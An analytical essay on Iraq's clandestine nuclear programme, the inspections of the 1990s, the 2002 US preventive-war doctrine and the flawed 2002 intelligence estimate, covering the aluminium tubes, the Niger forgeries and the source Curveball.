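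The analysts believed that the raid had probably left Iraq's long-range ambitions unchanged, and they noticed that Iraq was paying more attention to secrecy. They misjudged which routes to a bomb to take seriously. They thought that Iraq could get bomb material by the early 1990s only by rebuilding Osirak or building another reactor, either of which would produce plutonium. They considered laser enrichment and correctly judged the technology too immature. They also expected that a secret reactor would not stay secret for long.

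The analysts' forecast of the date was better than their reasoning. They said that Iraq could not produce bomb material before the 1990s without significantly more foreign help, and it did not produce any before then. They also have a narrow defence, because Iraq later said that it had formally decided to build a weapon only in 1988. Their assessment was still a false negative, because Iraq was already working on the fissile material and they did not know.

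### How Iraq hid the programme

Iraq hid the programme partly by staying in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Jafar reportedly persuaded Saddam that leaving would look like a confession and it was better to "stay inside and learn how to deceive them". Inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the new work continued elsewhere.

Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalls that IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha twice a year but saw only the declared facilities, which took up little more than a quarter of the site. Most of Iraq's clandestine activities there took place in undeclared buildings, according to Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*. Governments had assumed that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would keep their word, so the inspectors' job was to check what a state had declared, and they had little authority to look for anything else.

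Iraq also disguised its sites. It described the magnetic separation plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, as a transformer factory, and it developed centrifuges at a former Ministry of Agriculture site in Rashdiya. The Soviet KGB taught Iraqis how to disperse their plants and mask the heat they gave off.

The choice of magnetic separation helped too. The United States had used it to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then abandoned it and declassified much of the technology. Iraqi scientists could read about it in the open literature and buy the main equipment without being stopped by export controls. Some outsiders later called the process obsolete, but Thorne warned that modern computers and magnets had made it more practical for a country that didn't care about cost.

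### What inspectors found in 1991

UN Security Council Resolution 687, which set the Gulf War ceasefire terms in April 1991, required Iraq to declare its nuclear-weapons material and facilities and let the IAEA inspect them. Iraq first denied having any weapons-usable material, then declared little beyond what inspectors already knew about.

The first team arrived in May, looking for a suspected centrifuge programme. It found that coalition bombers had wrecked Tuwaitha and that Iraqis had stripped the buildings of equipment. Someone had further damaged one area after the bombing and scattered debris there from elsewhere. The team also saw signs of burned records. At Tarmiya the inspectors noticed a huge electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets, which made no sense for a transformer factory.

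As soon as the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs buried outside Tuwaitha. American veterans of the wartime bomb project studied photographs of the Tarmiya buildings, and the discs turned out to be magnets for separating uranium. A second team tried to find them in June. Guards kept the team out of a military camp for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. At another camp, while the guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two colleagues drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

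On 7 July Iraq admitted to magnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment. It also disclosed nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium, some imported from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and some extracted from its own phosphate ores. In September, inspectors seized documents from two buildings in central Baghdad, and Iraqi authorities held the inspectors in a car park for days. One document was a progress report on an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the fissile core. Iraq, which had denied doing any weapons work, admitted to weapons research in October.

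### How near Iraq was to a bomb

Iraq was pursuing several routes at once, and they were at different stages. The table combines the judgments of Albright and Reiter.

| Route | Progress before the war | When it might have produced a bomb or its material |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic separation | Main plant at least a year behind schedule | First 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium in 1992 at the earliest |
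| Centrifuges | One working machine, 1,000 planned | Enough uranium for one bomb in 1993 or 1994 |
| Crash programme | Several months behind a six-month plan | One device between mid-1991 and the end of the year |

The crash programme was Iraq's quickest route to a bomb. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, the Iraqi leadership ordered its scientists to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel and make a bomb within six months. The fuel included the load that France had delivered for Osirak, which Iraq still had after Israel destroyed the reactor. In 1983 the CIA had judged that the raid removed the option of diverting such fuel until Iraq rebuilt the reactor. In September 1990, while the crash programme was under way, Israeli leaders credited the raid with denying Saddam a bomb.

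Reiter doubts that Iraq could have finished even one device in 1991, because it had not yet made the centrifuges or the uranium gas that the plan required. A missile warhead would have taken considerably longer, because the design was about 120 cm across and Iraq's main missile needed one of 70 to 80 cm. Braut-Hegghammer describes Iraq as "on the threshold" of a weapons capability, which is fair if it means within a few years of having one. Saddam's decision to invade Kuwait, and the war and inspections that followed, prevented Iraq from acquiring that capability.

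### Hussein Kamel and the inspections to 1998

By early 1994 the IAEA had destroyed the nuclear equipment and buildings it knew about and removed all known weapons-usable material from Iraq. That August it began keeping inspectors in Baghdad permanently, and they could go anywhere without notice. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) dealt with chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles.

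On 8 August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government expected him to talk, so it hurried to make its own disclosures first. It gave the IAEA more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents, 17 tonnes of special steel and enough carbon fibre for over 1,000 centrifuges. It also revealed details of the crash programme, which four years of inspections had not uncovered. Baute, who directed the IAEA's Iraq office, maintains that inspectors had already worked out the broad extent of the nuclear effort. His claim is consistent with the 1995 disclosures, which were mostly records, leftover materials and history.

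Kamel met UN officials in Amman on 22 August. According to UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), he said Iraq had destroyed all its biological, chemical and missile weapons and that nuclear work had stopped. He also said Iraq had kept blueprints, and that Saddam's guards were hiding two missile launchers as a first step towards restarting production. Asked why Iraq still would not admit what it had done at Rashdiya, he replied that the strategy was "to hide, not to reveal the sites". He also described Hamza as "a professional liar".

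Kamel was an imperfect witness, because he disputed the officials' account of the crash programme and had a motive to play down his own part in the concealment. But he had just broken with Saddam and intended to work against him, so he had little reason to claim falsely that Iraq had disarmed.

This was hard to prove because Iraq had destroyed much of its equipment and paperwork in the summer of 1991 without inspectors present, which Baute calls its most damaging act of concealment. Inspectors later dug in the desert to count what remained. In August 1998, according to *Aziz-Butler 3 August Talks*, UN officials were still asking Iraq for its 1991 orders on what to destroy and what to keep.

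In October 1997 the IAEA reported that it had a coherent picture of Iraq's old nuclear programme (Dillon 2002, *L'AIEA en Iraq*). It had found no indication that Iraq had made a nuclear weapon or still had the physical means to make the material for one. The agency later added that "no indication" did not mean "non-existence". Items such as centrifuge components are easy to hide, and the agency thought it prudent to assume that Iraq had kept documents and samples.

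Gaps in inspection made even this limited assurance hard to maintain. After a 23-day absence in the autumn of 1997, the inspectors carried out more than 40 inspections to restore the technical basis for their monitoring, according to the United Nations' *IAEA Calls It 'Highly Unlikely' That Iraq Engaged in Proscribed Activities* (1997). They left again on 16 December 1998, because American and British air strikes were about to begin, and did not return for nearly four years.

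### When finding nothing means little

Analysts concluded from 1991 that missing evidence could mean good concealment. That is true, but how much a search that finds nothing should lower suspicion depends on how likely it was to find a real programme. Suppose an analyst initially thinks a secret programme is 50% likely, and assume for simplicity that searches never raise false alarms. If a real programme would escape notice 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 44%. If it would escape notice just 10% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to 9%.

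The percentages are invented, but the first case resembles the 1980s, when inspectors visited a few declared buildings twice a year. The second is closer to the mid-1990s, when they could search anywhere without warning. After December 1998 foreign governments were again judging Iraq mostly from satellite images, defectors and its attempts to buy equipment, and they now knew how well it had once deceived them. Baute thinks that people therefore took worst-case speculation at face value, an error that shaped the 2002 estimates. In an account revised in October 2002, Albright wrote that Iraq might already have obtained enough material abroad for a nuclear weapon, but that no evidence of this had emerged.

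## The 2002 US National Security Strategy and the case for acting on less evidence

In September 2002, with UN inspectors still absent from Iraq, President George W. Bush's administration published its National Security Strategy, a statement of the president's defence and foreign policy. The Strategy claimed a right to use force against threats that were still forming, and it treated uncertainty about hidden weapons as a reason to act sooner, rather than to hold back as the older legal rule required.

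### The Caroline test

The older rule comes from a dispute over a raid in December 1837. During a rebellion in Upper Canada, American sympathisers used the steamboat *Caroline* to supply rebels on an island in the Niagara River. Canadian militiamen crossed the border at night, drove off the crew, set the boat on fire and sent it towards Niagara Falls. An American, Amos Durfee, died. Britain called the raid self-defence. In 1841 Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, replied that Britain would have to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". According to POGO's *Preemptive War and International Law*, Webster's formula became the most widely accepted standard for striking first in self-defence. It also requires the force to be proportionate to the threat.

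A government needs a great deal of evidence to meet Webster's test, although Webster did not mention evidence. It must know roughly when the attack will come and have grounds for thinking that warnings, negotiation or stronger defences would fail. The attack must also be so close that there is no time left to check the evidence further. Armies about to attack often supply this evidence by calling up reserves and massing near a border. The test therefore allows a first strike only when the chance of a mistake is small.

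*The Merits of the Case*, a study of the dispute, cites a historian who concluded that the raid that produced Webster's test hardly met its requirements. The Nuremberg judges nevertheless used Webster's words when they rejected Germany's claim to have invaded Norway in self-defence. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers still disagree about whether that ever permits a state to strike first.

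### What the strategy no longer required

The Bush administration set out its policy in the strategy's fifth chapter, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends* (White House, 2002). The chapter acknowledged that legal scholars had usually looked for a visible mobilisation of forces as a sign of imminent attack, but argued that terrorists and "rogue states", its term for hostile and lawless regimes, would give no such sign. Each of its key phrases removes something that a state would previously have had to prove before attacking first.

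| Wording | What the attacker no longer has to prove |
|---|---|
| "adapt the concept of imminent threat" | That the enemy is visibly preparing to attack |
| "capabilities and objectives" | That the enemy has decided to attack |
| "uncertainty remains as to the time and place" | When and where the attack would come |
| "before they are able to threaten or use" the weapons | That the enemy already has usable weapons |

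The phrase about time and place leaves open when and where the enemy will attack, but not whether it will. However, an attack with no known date may never come, and evidence of preparations was the main way to show that it would. In place of that evidence, the administration relied on its definition of rogue states as regimes that hate the United States, sponsor terrorism and are determined to acquire weapons of mass destruction. Once officials have put a country in that category, they no longer have to establish its intentions separately. The Arms Control Association similarly read the policy as assuming that hostile states already had such weapons and intended to use them.

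In December 2002, Brookings' *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* objected that the administration had stretched the word "preemption" to cover preventive war, and warned that such a broad doctrine carried serious risks. American governments had used preventive force before, and had argued about whether it was legal and wise. The 2002 strategy was new in making preventive force a formal doctrine, according to Brookings' *Preventive Force in US National Security Strategy*.

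The administration said it would not use force against every emerging threat. It also promised to improve its intelligence and to assess the worst dangers jointly with its allies. The promise of joint assessment resembles Dipert's view that a state should be able to persuade friendly governments. But the administration did not make its allies' agreement a condition of acting, and it never stated how sure it would have to be before using force.

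### Testing the premises

The argument for acting early has three premises: some enemies cannot be deterred, they can hide their weapons, and an attack would do vast harm. If all three are true, waiting for proof is dangerous.

The administration held that deterrence "will not work" against terrorists who seek martyrdom and have no territory to threaten. It made the weaker claim that threats of retaliation were "less likely to work" against the leaders of rogue states. It linked the two threats by pointing to the overlap between states that sponsor terrorism and states that seek these weapons. The case against Iraq therefore depended heavily on whether Saddam Hussein would give weapons to terrorists. *WMD in Iraq* (2004), a report by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, concluded that officials had insisted without evidence that he would.

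There was also some evidence that Saddam himself could be deterred. Iraq had plenty of chemical weapons during the 1991 war but did not use them. According to Carnegie, Tariq Aziz, Iraq's former foreign minister, said this was because Iraq had been warned of retaliation. Aziz was not a neutral witness, and Iraq may have had other reasons, but its restraint is hard to reconcile with the view that threats could not deter Saddam.

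The premise about hidden weapons had better support, since Iraq had concealed a large enrichment programme in the 1980s. But a state's skill at hiding weapons is not evidence that it has any. Some weapons are also much easier to hide than others. The administration wrote in 2006 that biological weapons, unlike nuclear ones, do not require hard-to-acquire infrastructure. Carnegie criticised officials for treating nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a single "WMD threat", which distorted the comparison of the war's costs and benefits. Combining them made it easy to imagine a weapon as destructive as a nuclear bomb and as easy to hide as a biological one.

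The administration conceded that no new threat rivalled the destructive power of the Soviet Union, which the United States had relied on deterrence to counter for decades. Vast potential harm is therefore not enough to justify a preventive attack, so the argument depends on the claim that the new enemies cannot be deterred.

The administration concluded that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction". That is true, but it covers only *M* in the rule set out earlier, the harm from missing a real programme. The administration promised to weigh the consequences of its actions, but it did not discuss *F*, the harm from attacking a state that has no programme, or *q*, the chance that waiting would settle the question in time. In Iraq, *q* was not obviously small, since inspectors returned in November 2002 and no reactor was about to start up.

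### The "smoking gun"

On 8 September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, told CNN that "we don't want the smoking gun" to be a mushroom cloud. Bush argued in *Address to the Nation on Iraq From Cincinnati, Ohio* (2002) on 7 October, days before Congress voted on the use of force, that the country faced clear evidence of peril and could not wait for final proof, which could come as a mushroom cloud.

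The image of a nuclear explosion as proof leaves out the evidence that might appear between a first suspicion and an explosion. Inspectors may find signs while a state is building its plants, running them or making the weapon. Bush could have asked for more proof than he had without waiting for an explosion, which would have been conclusive but too late.

Bush stated as fact that Iraq "possesses and produces" chemical and biological weapons. He was less certain about how close Saddam was to a nuclear weapon: "we don't know exactly, and that's the problem". He recalled that before the Gulf War the best intelligence had put an Iraqi bomb eight to ten years away, but inspectors later learned that Iraq would probably have had one by 1993. He concluded that Americans had "every reason to assume the worst". He also warned that Iraq could have a nuclear weapon in less than a year if it produced,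 bought or stole enough highly enriched uranium. Getting the uranium is the hardest part of making such a bomb, so the warning was much weaker than it sounded. US intelligence agencies had finished their estimate a few days earlier.

Some of the evidence in the speech was also weaker than Bush implied. He cited a defector, an Iraqi nuclear engineer, for the claim that Saddam had ordered the nuclear programme to continue. The engineer was Khidhir Hamza, according to a note to the published transcript, and several former colleagues disputed his reliability. Bush said that Hussein Kamel's defection in 1995 had forced Iraq to admit making anthrax, but did not mention that Kamel had told UN officials that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons.

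### The one percent doctrine

The journalist Ron Suskind attributed a more extreme position to Vice President Dick Cheney in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). In Suskind's account, Cheney learned in November 2001 that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden, and responded that if there was a 1% chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a bomb, the government had to treat it as a certainty "in terms of our response".

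Treating a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty may be a good rule for deciding what to investigate, because an investigation does little harm compared with a nuclear attack, but it is a very poor rule for deciding whom to bomb. Suppose that twenty states each have an independent 1% chance of running a secret weapons programme. A government that followed the rule would attack all twenty. On average, it would hit 0.2 real programmes and 19.8 innocent targets. The probability that none of the twenty has a programme is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the attacks would probably remove no weapons programmes.

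A 1% threshold can still be right if missing a real programme is 99 times as bad as striking an innocent target and waiting would not reveal the truth. If waiting has a 50% chance of revealing the truth in time, missing a real programme has to be 198 times as bad, and if the chance is 90%, it has to be 990 times as bad. Cheney's rule sets the same threshold in every case, without any comparison of the two harms. Other governments could also adopt it. Each of the twenty states might reasonably see at least a 1% chance that Washington would attack it, and so claim the right to strike first.

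### Arguments for a lower standard of proof

Legal scholars have defended early action more carefully. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019) begins with domestic criminal law. If force is the only way to stop an attacker, it is hard to see why the victim must wait until the attack is imminent. The article concludes that the law should drop the imminence requirement, and suggests that this has implications for preventive war. The reasoning is sound when we know that force is necessary, but a government that expects an attack years from now can rarely know this, which is why Dipert treats imminence as a stand-in for knowledge.

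In *Preventive War*, the judge Richard Posner (2004) used an example to answer whether an attack must be imminent before a state may strike first. In it, an enemy has a 50% chance of attacking later, and the attack would cost the victim 100. The victim could spend 15 on defences and reduce its expected loss from 50 to 20, for a total cost of 35. Striking now would cost 5 and remove the danger, so Posner considers the strike justified. However, these figures count only the costs to the state that strikes first, and leave out the people it would kill in a country that had a 50% chance of never attacking.

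*Consequentialism for beginners* (2004), a reply on the blog Crooked Timber, objects to Posner's method. A perfectly rational decision-maker would do best by calculating each case separately, but real people handle probabilities less well, especially when a catastrophe is improbable and its consequences are incalculable. So they may do better with a general rule against preemptive wars. The objection also applies to the decision rule used here.

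Eric Posner and Alan Sykes modelled decisions to use force against rogue states in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum* (2005). They concluded that under certain conditions the law might properly allow self-defence before a threat is imminent. This claim is more limited than the administration's, because a government would still have to show that the conditions hold for a particular state, and calling it a rogue state would not be enough.

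In *The Use of Force Against States that Might Have Weapons*, Waxman (2009) expects that in the hardest future crises the intelligence will be open to reasonable debate and nobody will be able to settle it with high certainty. He proposes a narrow exception to the need for Security Council authorisation, for cases where force is reasonably necessary by an objective standard. A government's sincere belief that the weapons existed would not be enough. He accepts that deciding how much certainty is reasonable involves policy choices about which risks to run.

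An objective test would improve on the 2002 strategy because other states could check the attacker's reasoning against a common standard. But it would be hard to apply before an attack, since governments usually keep their best intelligence secret. Reasonable assessments can also be wrong. Many governments believed in 2002 that Iraq had chemical or biological weapons, so an objective test might not have prevented the error.

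### The UN panel's answer and the 2006 strategy

In September 2003 the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, told the General Assembly that some states now claimed a right to attack others that were still developing weapons. He warned that this could spread the lawless use of force, and he appointed a High-level Panel to study the problem. In its December 2004 report, *A More Secure World*, the panel accepted that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent, nothing else would stop it and the response is proportionate. The panel said that a government with good evidence of a more distant threat should take that evidence to the Security Council. The Council should then ask, among other things, whether the threat is clear and serious enough, and whether acting would probably do more harm than not acting.

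The panel argued that if the Council refused to authorise force, there would "by definition" be time for negotiation, deterrence and containment, and for reconsidering force later. The panel also rejected preventive attacks by states acting alone, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all". This is a strong answer to the one percent doctrine, but it does not account for cases where the chance to strike ends long before the enemy can attack. If Begin had gone to the Council in 1981 and lost, he could have tried diplomacy again, but by his own reasoning he could not have bombed Osirak once it was running.

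The Bush administration published its second *National Security Strategy* in March 2006, after American inspectors had found no weapons stockpiles in Iraq. It admitted that the pre-war estimates of those stockpiles "were wrong" and expressed a strong preference for diplomacy. But it repeated that the United States might use force first even if the time and place of an enemy's attack were uncertain, and that preemption's place in its strategy "remains the same". Stephen Hadley, by then the national security adviser, conceded that "we need better intelligence", according to CBS News' *Bush Reaffirms Strike-First Policy*.

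The administration drew three lessons from Iraq. The first was that intelligence had to improve. The second was that some uncertainty about hidden programmes would always remain, as the surprise of 1991 had shown. The third was that Saddam had "forced" the United States and its allies to act by refusing to clear up the ambiguity he had created. None of these lessons raised the standard of proof, and the third kept the burden of proof on the suspected state. If some uncertainty will always remain, a government has to decide how much it will accept before it attacks, and the administration still did not say how much it would accept.

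In its 2006 strategy, the Bush administration reasoned about Iran much as it had about Iraq. It said Iran's "true intentions" were clear from its refusal to negotiate in good faith or give inspectors the access they wanted, and from its president's threats against Israel. Susan Rice, a critic at Brookings, objected in *Statement on the 2006 National Security Strategy* (2006) that the administration had reaffirmed a "discredited doctrine" and merely moved its target from Iraq to Iran. She also said that four years of preoccupation with Iraq had given Iran time to pursue its nuclear ambitions.

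## The intelligence on Iraq's weapons in October 2002

When the Bush administration began making its case against Iraq in September 2002, the US intelligence agencies had never written a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. An NIE is the agencies' joint written judgment on a question, with any dissents recorded. Senator Richard Durbin asked for one on 9 September, and three other senators wrote with similar requests over the next eight days.

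An NIE usually takes three to six months, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's July 2004 report on prewar intelligence. The agencies finished this one in about three weeks. They took much of the text from earlier papers, circulated a draft on 23 September, argued over it at an all-day meeting on the 25th and approved it on 1 October. They skipped the usual review by outside experts. A senior official involved later said that such a panel would only have been "an amen chorus", because nobody held different views.

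Several analysts told the committee that they would have worded the estimate more carefully with more time, but most thought their main conclusions would have been the same. The committee agreed that haste had not caused the basic errors. Still, the wording mattered. The estimate stated that Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons", and two CIA analysts said afterwards that the statement should have begun with "we judge" or "we assess".

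### What the estimate claimed

The White House declassified the main judgments in July 2003, and the Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints them with their confidence levels.

| Judgment | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Iraq has chemical and biological weapons | High |
| Iraq could make a nuclear weapon in months to a year once it has enough weapons-grade material | High |
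| Iraq has no nuclear weapon or material for one, but is likely to have a weapon by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate |
| When Saddam would use such weapons, and whether he would attack the United States secretly or share them with al-Qaeda | Low |

The agencies had the least confidence about whether Saddam would help terrorists, and the case for war depended heavily on that question. They thought he was avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States because he feared giving it a stronger reason for war. They expected him to attempt such attacks if he believed his regime was about to fall, so by their account an invasion would increase the danger.

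The estimate said that Iraq had resumed chemical weapons production and probably held between 100 and 500 tonnes, but that there was "little specific information" about the stockpile. The claim of renewed production was based mainly on satellite images, according to the Silberman-Robb commission's *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of a presidential inquiry. The estimate also said that most parts of Iraq's biological weapons programme were larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War.

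### Months to a year, or 2007 to 2009

The estimate's date for an Iraqi nuclear weapon depended on where Iraq got its fissile material. If Iraq acquired enough from abroad, it could make a weapon "within several months to a year". Without foreign material, it probably could not make one until 2007 to 2009, because it had little experience of running centrifuges and would struggle to buy the equipment. The agencies also described a "much less likely" case, in which Iraq could make enough material for a weapon by 2005 to 2007 if it obtained suitable centrifuge tubes in 2002 and already had everything else it needed.

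The agencies had high confidence that Iraq could build a bomb quickly if someone gave it the fissile material, which is the hardest part to make. This did not imply that they expected Iraq to get the material.

There was little evidence that Iraq would meet the condition. The declassified passages describe no attempt to buy highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The foreign purchases they mention were of uranium ore and yellowcake, a refined form of natural uranium that Iraq would still have had to enrich. Iraq already had about 550 tonnes of yellowcake and low-enriched uranium, which international inspectors checked once a year. Even if every report that Iraq sought uranium in Africa had been true, the 2007 to 2009 figure would still have applied.

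The agencies also worded the longer estimate inconsistently. In one place they wrote that Iraq probably could not make a weapon *until* 2007 to 2009, and in another that it was likely to have one *by* then. In the second version they predicted that Iraq would succeed, rather than just giving the earliest probable date.

The CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), the unclassified paper published on 4 October, gave rounded versions of both estimates. Iraq could have a nuclear weapon within a year if it obtained material from abroad, and otherwise in the last half of the decade. Three days later, in his Cincinnati speech, Bush used only the shorter estimate, and he applied it even to uranium that Iraq might produce itself. But the 2007 to 2009 estimate was based on the time Iraq would need to produce its own uranium.

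### The aluminium tubes

The longer figure assumed that Iraq was rebuilding its enrichment programme. In December 2000 the agencies had seen no major steps towards this. In March 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium alloy tubes, and they obtained samples from a shipment seized overseas. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes as rotors, the fast-spinning cylinders inside gas centrifuges. It argued that the alloy, the price and the tight manufacturing tolerances far exceeded what an ordinary rocket would need. The Army's experts on conventional weapons, at the National Ground Intelligence Center, supported the CIA, judging that the tubes would make poor rocket bodies.

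The Department of Energy, which employs the government's nuclear experts, disagreed. In April 2001 it judged that the purchase "more likely supports a different application, such as conventional ordnance production", according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Key False Statements*. That August it published details of an Iraqi artillery rocket, the Nasser 81, whose body had the same dimensions as the tubes, including wall thickness. Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 that it used the same alloy in these rockets. The Army centre's two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the rocket's dimensions. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) and the IAEA sided with the Energy Department.

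The tubes could have worked in a centrifuge, but badly. Tests at Oak Ridge, an Energy Department laboratory, suggested that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 such centrifuges to make one bomb a year. The centrifuge that Iraq had built with German help before 1991 was four to five times as effective. Iraq was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 machines, far more than any country secretly seeking a bomb had run. INR thought that such a large order made it more likely that the tubes were for rockets.

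CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) analysts compared the tubes with older centrifuges, including one designed by the engineer Gernot Zippe. The DIA believed that Zippe's rotors had walls 2.8 mm thick, similar to those of the Iraqi tubes. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* recounts that the correct figure was about 1 mm, but the error got into the estimate.

The CIA also had a contractor spin a tube to see if it was strong enough for a centrifuge, and did not include the Energy Department. A CIA analyst explained to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, "we were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove". In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied to make the Nasser 81. The agency refused because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges.

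Every agency agreed that the tubes could serve as rotors, but this would have been true whether Iraq wanted them for centrifuges or rockets, so it did little to settle the dispute. The exact match with a known Iraqi rocket was much stronger evidence, because it was to be expected if Iraq was making rockets and an odd coincidence otherwise. The CIA replied that the rockets were probably a cover story. Iraq had lied often enough to make that possible, but analysts who reasoned this way could dismiss any evidence for rockets as part of the deception. The tight tolerances were puzzling for rockets, but the Energy Department suggested that inexperienced engineers often demand too much precision when they copy someone else's design.

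Officials presented the CIA's view as settled before the estimate existed. In her "smoking gun" interview on 8 September, Condoleezza Rice also said that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". Four days later Bush told the United Nations that they were "used to enrich uranium for a nuclear weapon", according to Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*. The agencies had been arguing about the tubes since spring 2001, but George Tenet, who headed the CIA and oversaw the other agencies, told the Senate committee that he did not learn of the disagreement until September 2002.

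### The uranium from Niger

In October 2001 a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger planned to ship several tonnes of uranium to Iraq. Two more reports arrived by early 2002, and one included the purported "verbatim text" of an agreement for 500 tonnes. Analysts at the CIA, the DIA and the Energy Department thought the first report could be true. INR called it "highly suspect", because a French consortium controlled Niger's uranium industry and Niger was unlikely to take the risk.

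After Vice President Cheney asked for more information, the CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger in February 2002. Niger's former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no contract to sell uranium to Iraq. But he also said that an Iraqi delegation had come in 1999 to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he had taken to mean uranium. Wilson's trip weakened the claim that Niger had agreed to a sale but gave some support to the idea that Iraq was interested in one.

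The estimate said that Iraq was "vigorously trying to procure" uranium ore and yellowcake, but that the agencies could not confirm whether it had obtained any. The estimate left the subject out of its main judgments. A CIA nuclear analyst later regretted that it had used the word "vigorously" without a caveat.

On 9 October 2002, just after the estimate came out, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome copies of the supposed agreement. INR soon warned the other agencies that the papers might be fake, but the CIA did not examine them for months. In his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, Bush said the British government had learned that Saddam had recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa.

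The documents were crude forgeries. They had misspelled words and wrong official titles, and one referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", though that date was a Friday. The IAEA recognised them as forgeries as soon as it reviewed them. In April 2003 the CIA withdrew its three original reports after concluding that they were based on the same forged papers. The reports were therefore not independent of one another, and the documents could not confirm them.

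### Curveball

The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came almost entirely from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball who was seeking asylum in Germany. German intelligence questioned him and passed summaries to the DIA, but would not let the Americans interview him. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the DIA circulated almost 100 reports of his statements. He described factories on trucks that could move to avoid inspectors, and said that one had begun making biological agents in 1997.

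CIA analysts found Curveball's account detailed and technically plausible. It also made sense that Iraq would switch to mobile factories after inspectors had found its fixed ones. Largely because of Curveball, the agencies went from judging that Iraq could have biological weapons to judging that it did.

The Silberman-Robb commission found that there had been several warnings about Curveball before October 2002. An American official who met him in May 2000 noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although his handlers had said he spoke none. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trucks used. Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. In April 2002 another foreign service wrote that it was inclined to believe much of Curveball's reporting, but that some of his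 behaviour was "typical of individuals we would normally assess as fabricators".

The estimate cited several sources for the mobile laboratories, Curveball and three others who had provided one report each. The DIA had warned in May 2002 that one of the three was a fabricator, but it failed to withdraw his report, and analysts used it again. Another took back his story in October 2003. The estimate called Curveball "credible", which apparently meant only that his descriptions were technically possible. No agency dissented, and analysts outside the CIA did not know about many of the doubts about him.

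In late September or early October 2002, a representative of Curveball's handlers told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball was "crazy" and might be inventing things. The division chief said he was not very concerned because he assumed the agency had other evidence. CIA officers argued about Curveball over the winter, but Colin Powell still used his claims in a presentation to the UN Security Council in February 2003. After the invasion, investigators found that Curveball had lost his job in 1995 and had been abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at a mobile biological weapons factory. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain why satellite images showed a wall blocking the route he said the mobile factories used. The agency withdrew his reports that May.

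### Where the dissents stood

INR wrote the fullest dissent. It believed Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to maintain and acquire related capabilities. But it did not find "a compelling case" for a full programme, and it refused to estimate when Iraq would complete work that INR did not see happening. INR was closer to the truth than any other agency, though it still overestimated what Iraq was doing.

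The Department of Energy (DOE) held that the tubes were probably for rockets but that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme anyway. The department cited, among other things, Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and other equipment, and the reports about African uranium. The Silberman-Robb commission considered this a weak argument, because there was no evidence that the magnets were for nuclear use and the uranium reports were already in doubt. A department analyst denied that anyone had applied political pressure, but admitted that "DOE didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding the programme.

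Readers could easily miss the dissents:

- INR's view of the nuclear programme came at the end of the main judgments, with a pointer to it in the first paragraph.
- The Energy Department's view of the tubes was one sentence in brackets, inside a secondary point.
- INR's opinion that the African uranium claims were "highly dubious" was on page 84, in an annex about the tubes. The claims themselves were on page 24.

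The phrase "most agencies" also made the majority look more expert than it was. On the tubes, the majority consisted of the CIA, the DIA and two agencies that mainly collect intercepted communications and images. The four agencies that analyse all kinds of intelligence were evenly split, and the nuclear experts disagreed with the CIA.

### What the public read

The CIA's unclassified paper appeared a week before Congress voted on the war. Officials had begun it in May 2002 at the request of a White House committee, and later added a declassified version of the estimate's main judgments. In the process, the wording became more certain and more alarming.

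| Subject | Classified estimate | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological programme | "We judge" that it is active | It is active |
| Chemical stockpile | Probably 100 to 500 tonnes, but "little specific information" | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Tubes | The Energy Department disagrees | "Some" specialists disagree |
| Small unmanned aircraft | The Air Force doubts that their main purpose is to spread germs or chemicals | No dissent, but "most analysts" think they are for germs |
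| Germ attack on the United States | Probable if the regime fears for its survival, or possibly for revenge | Iraq could deliver germs "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

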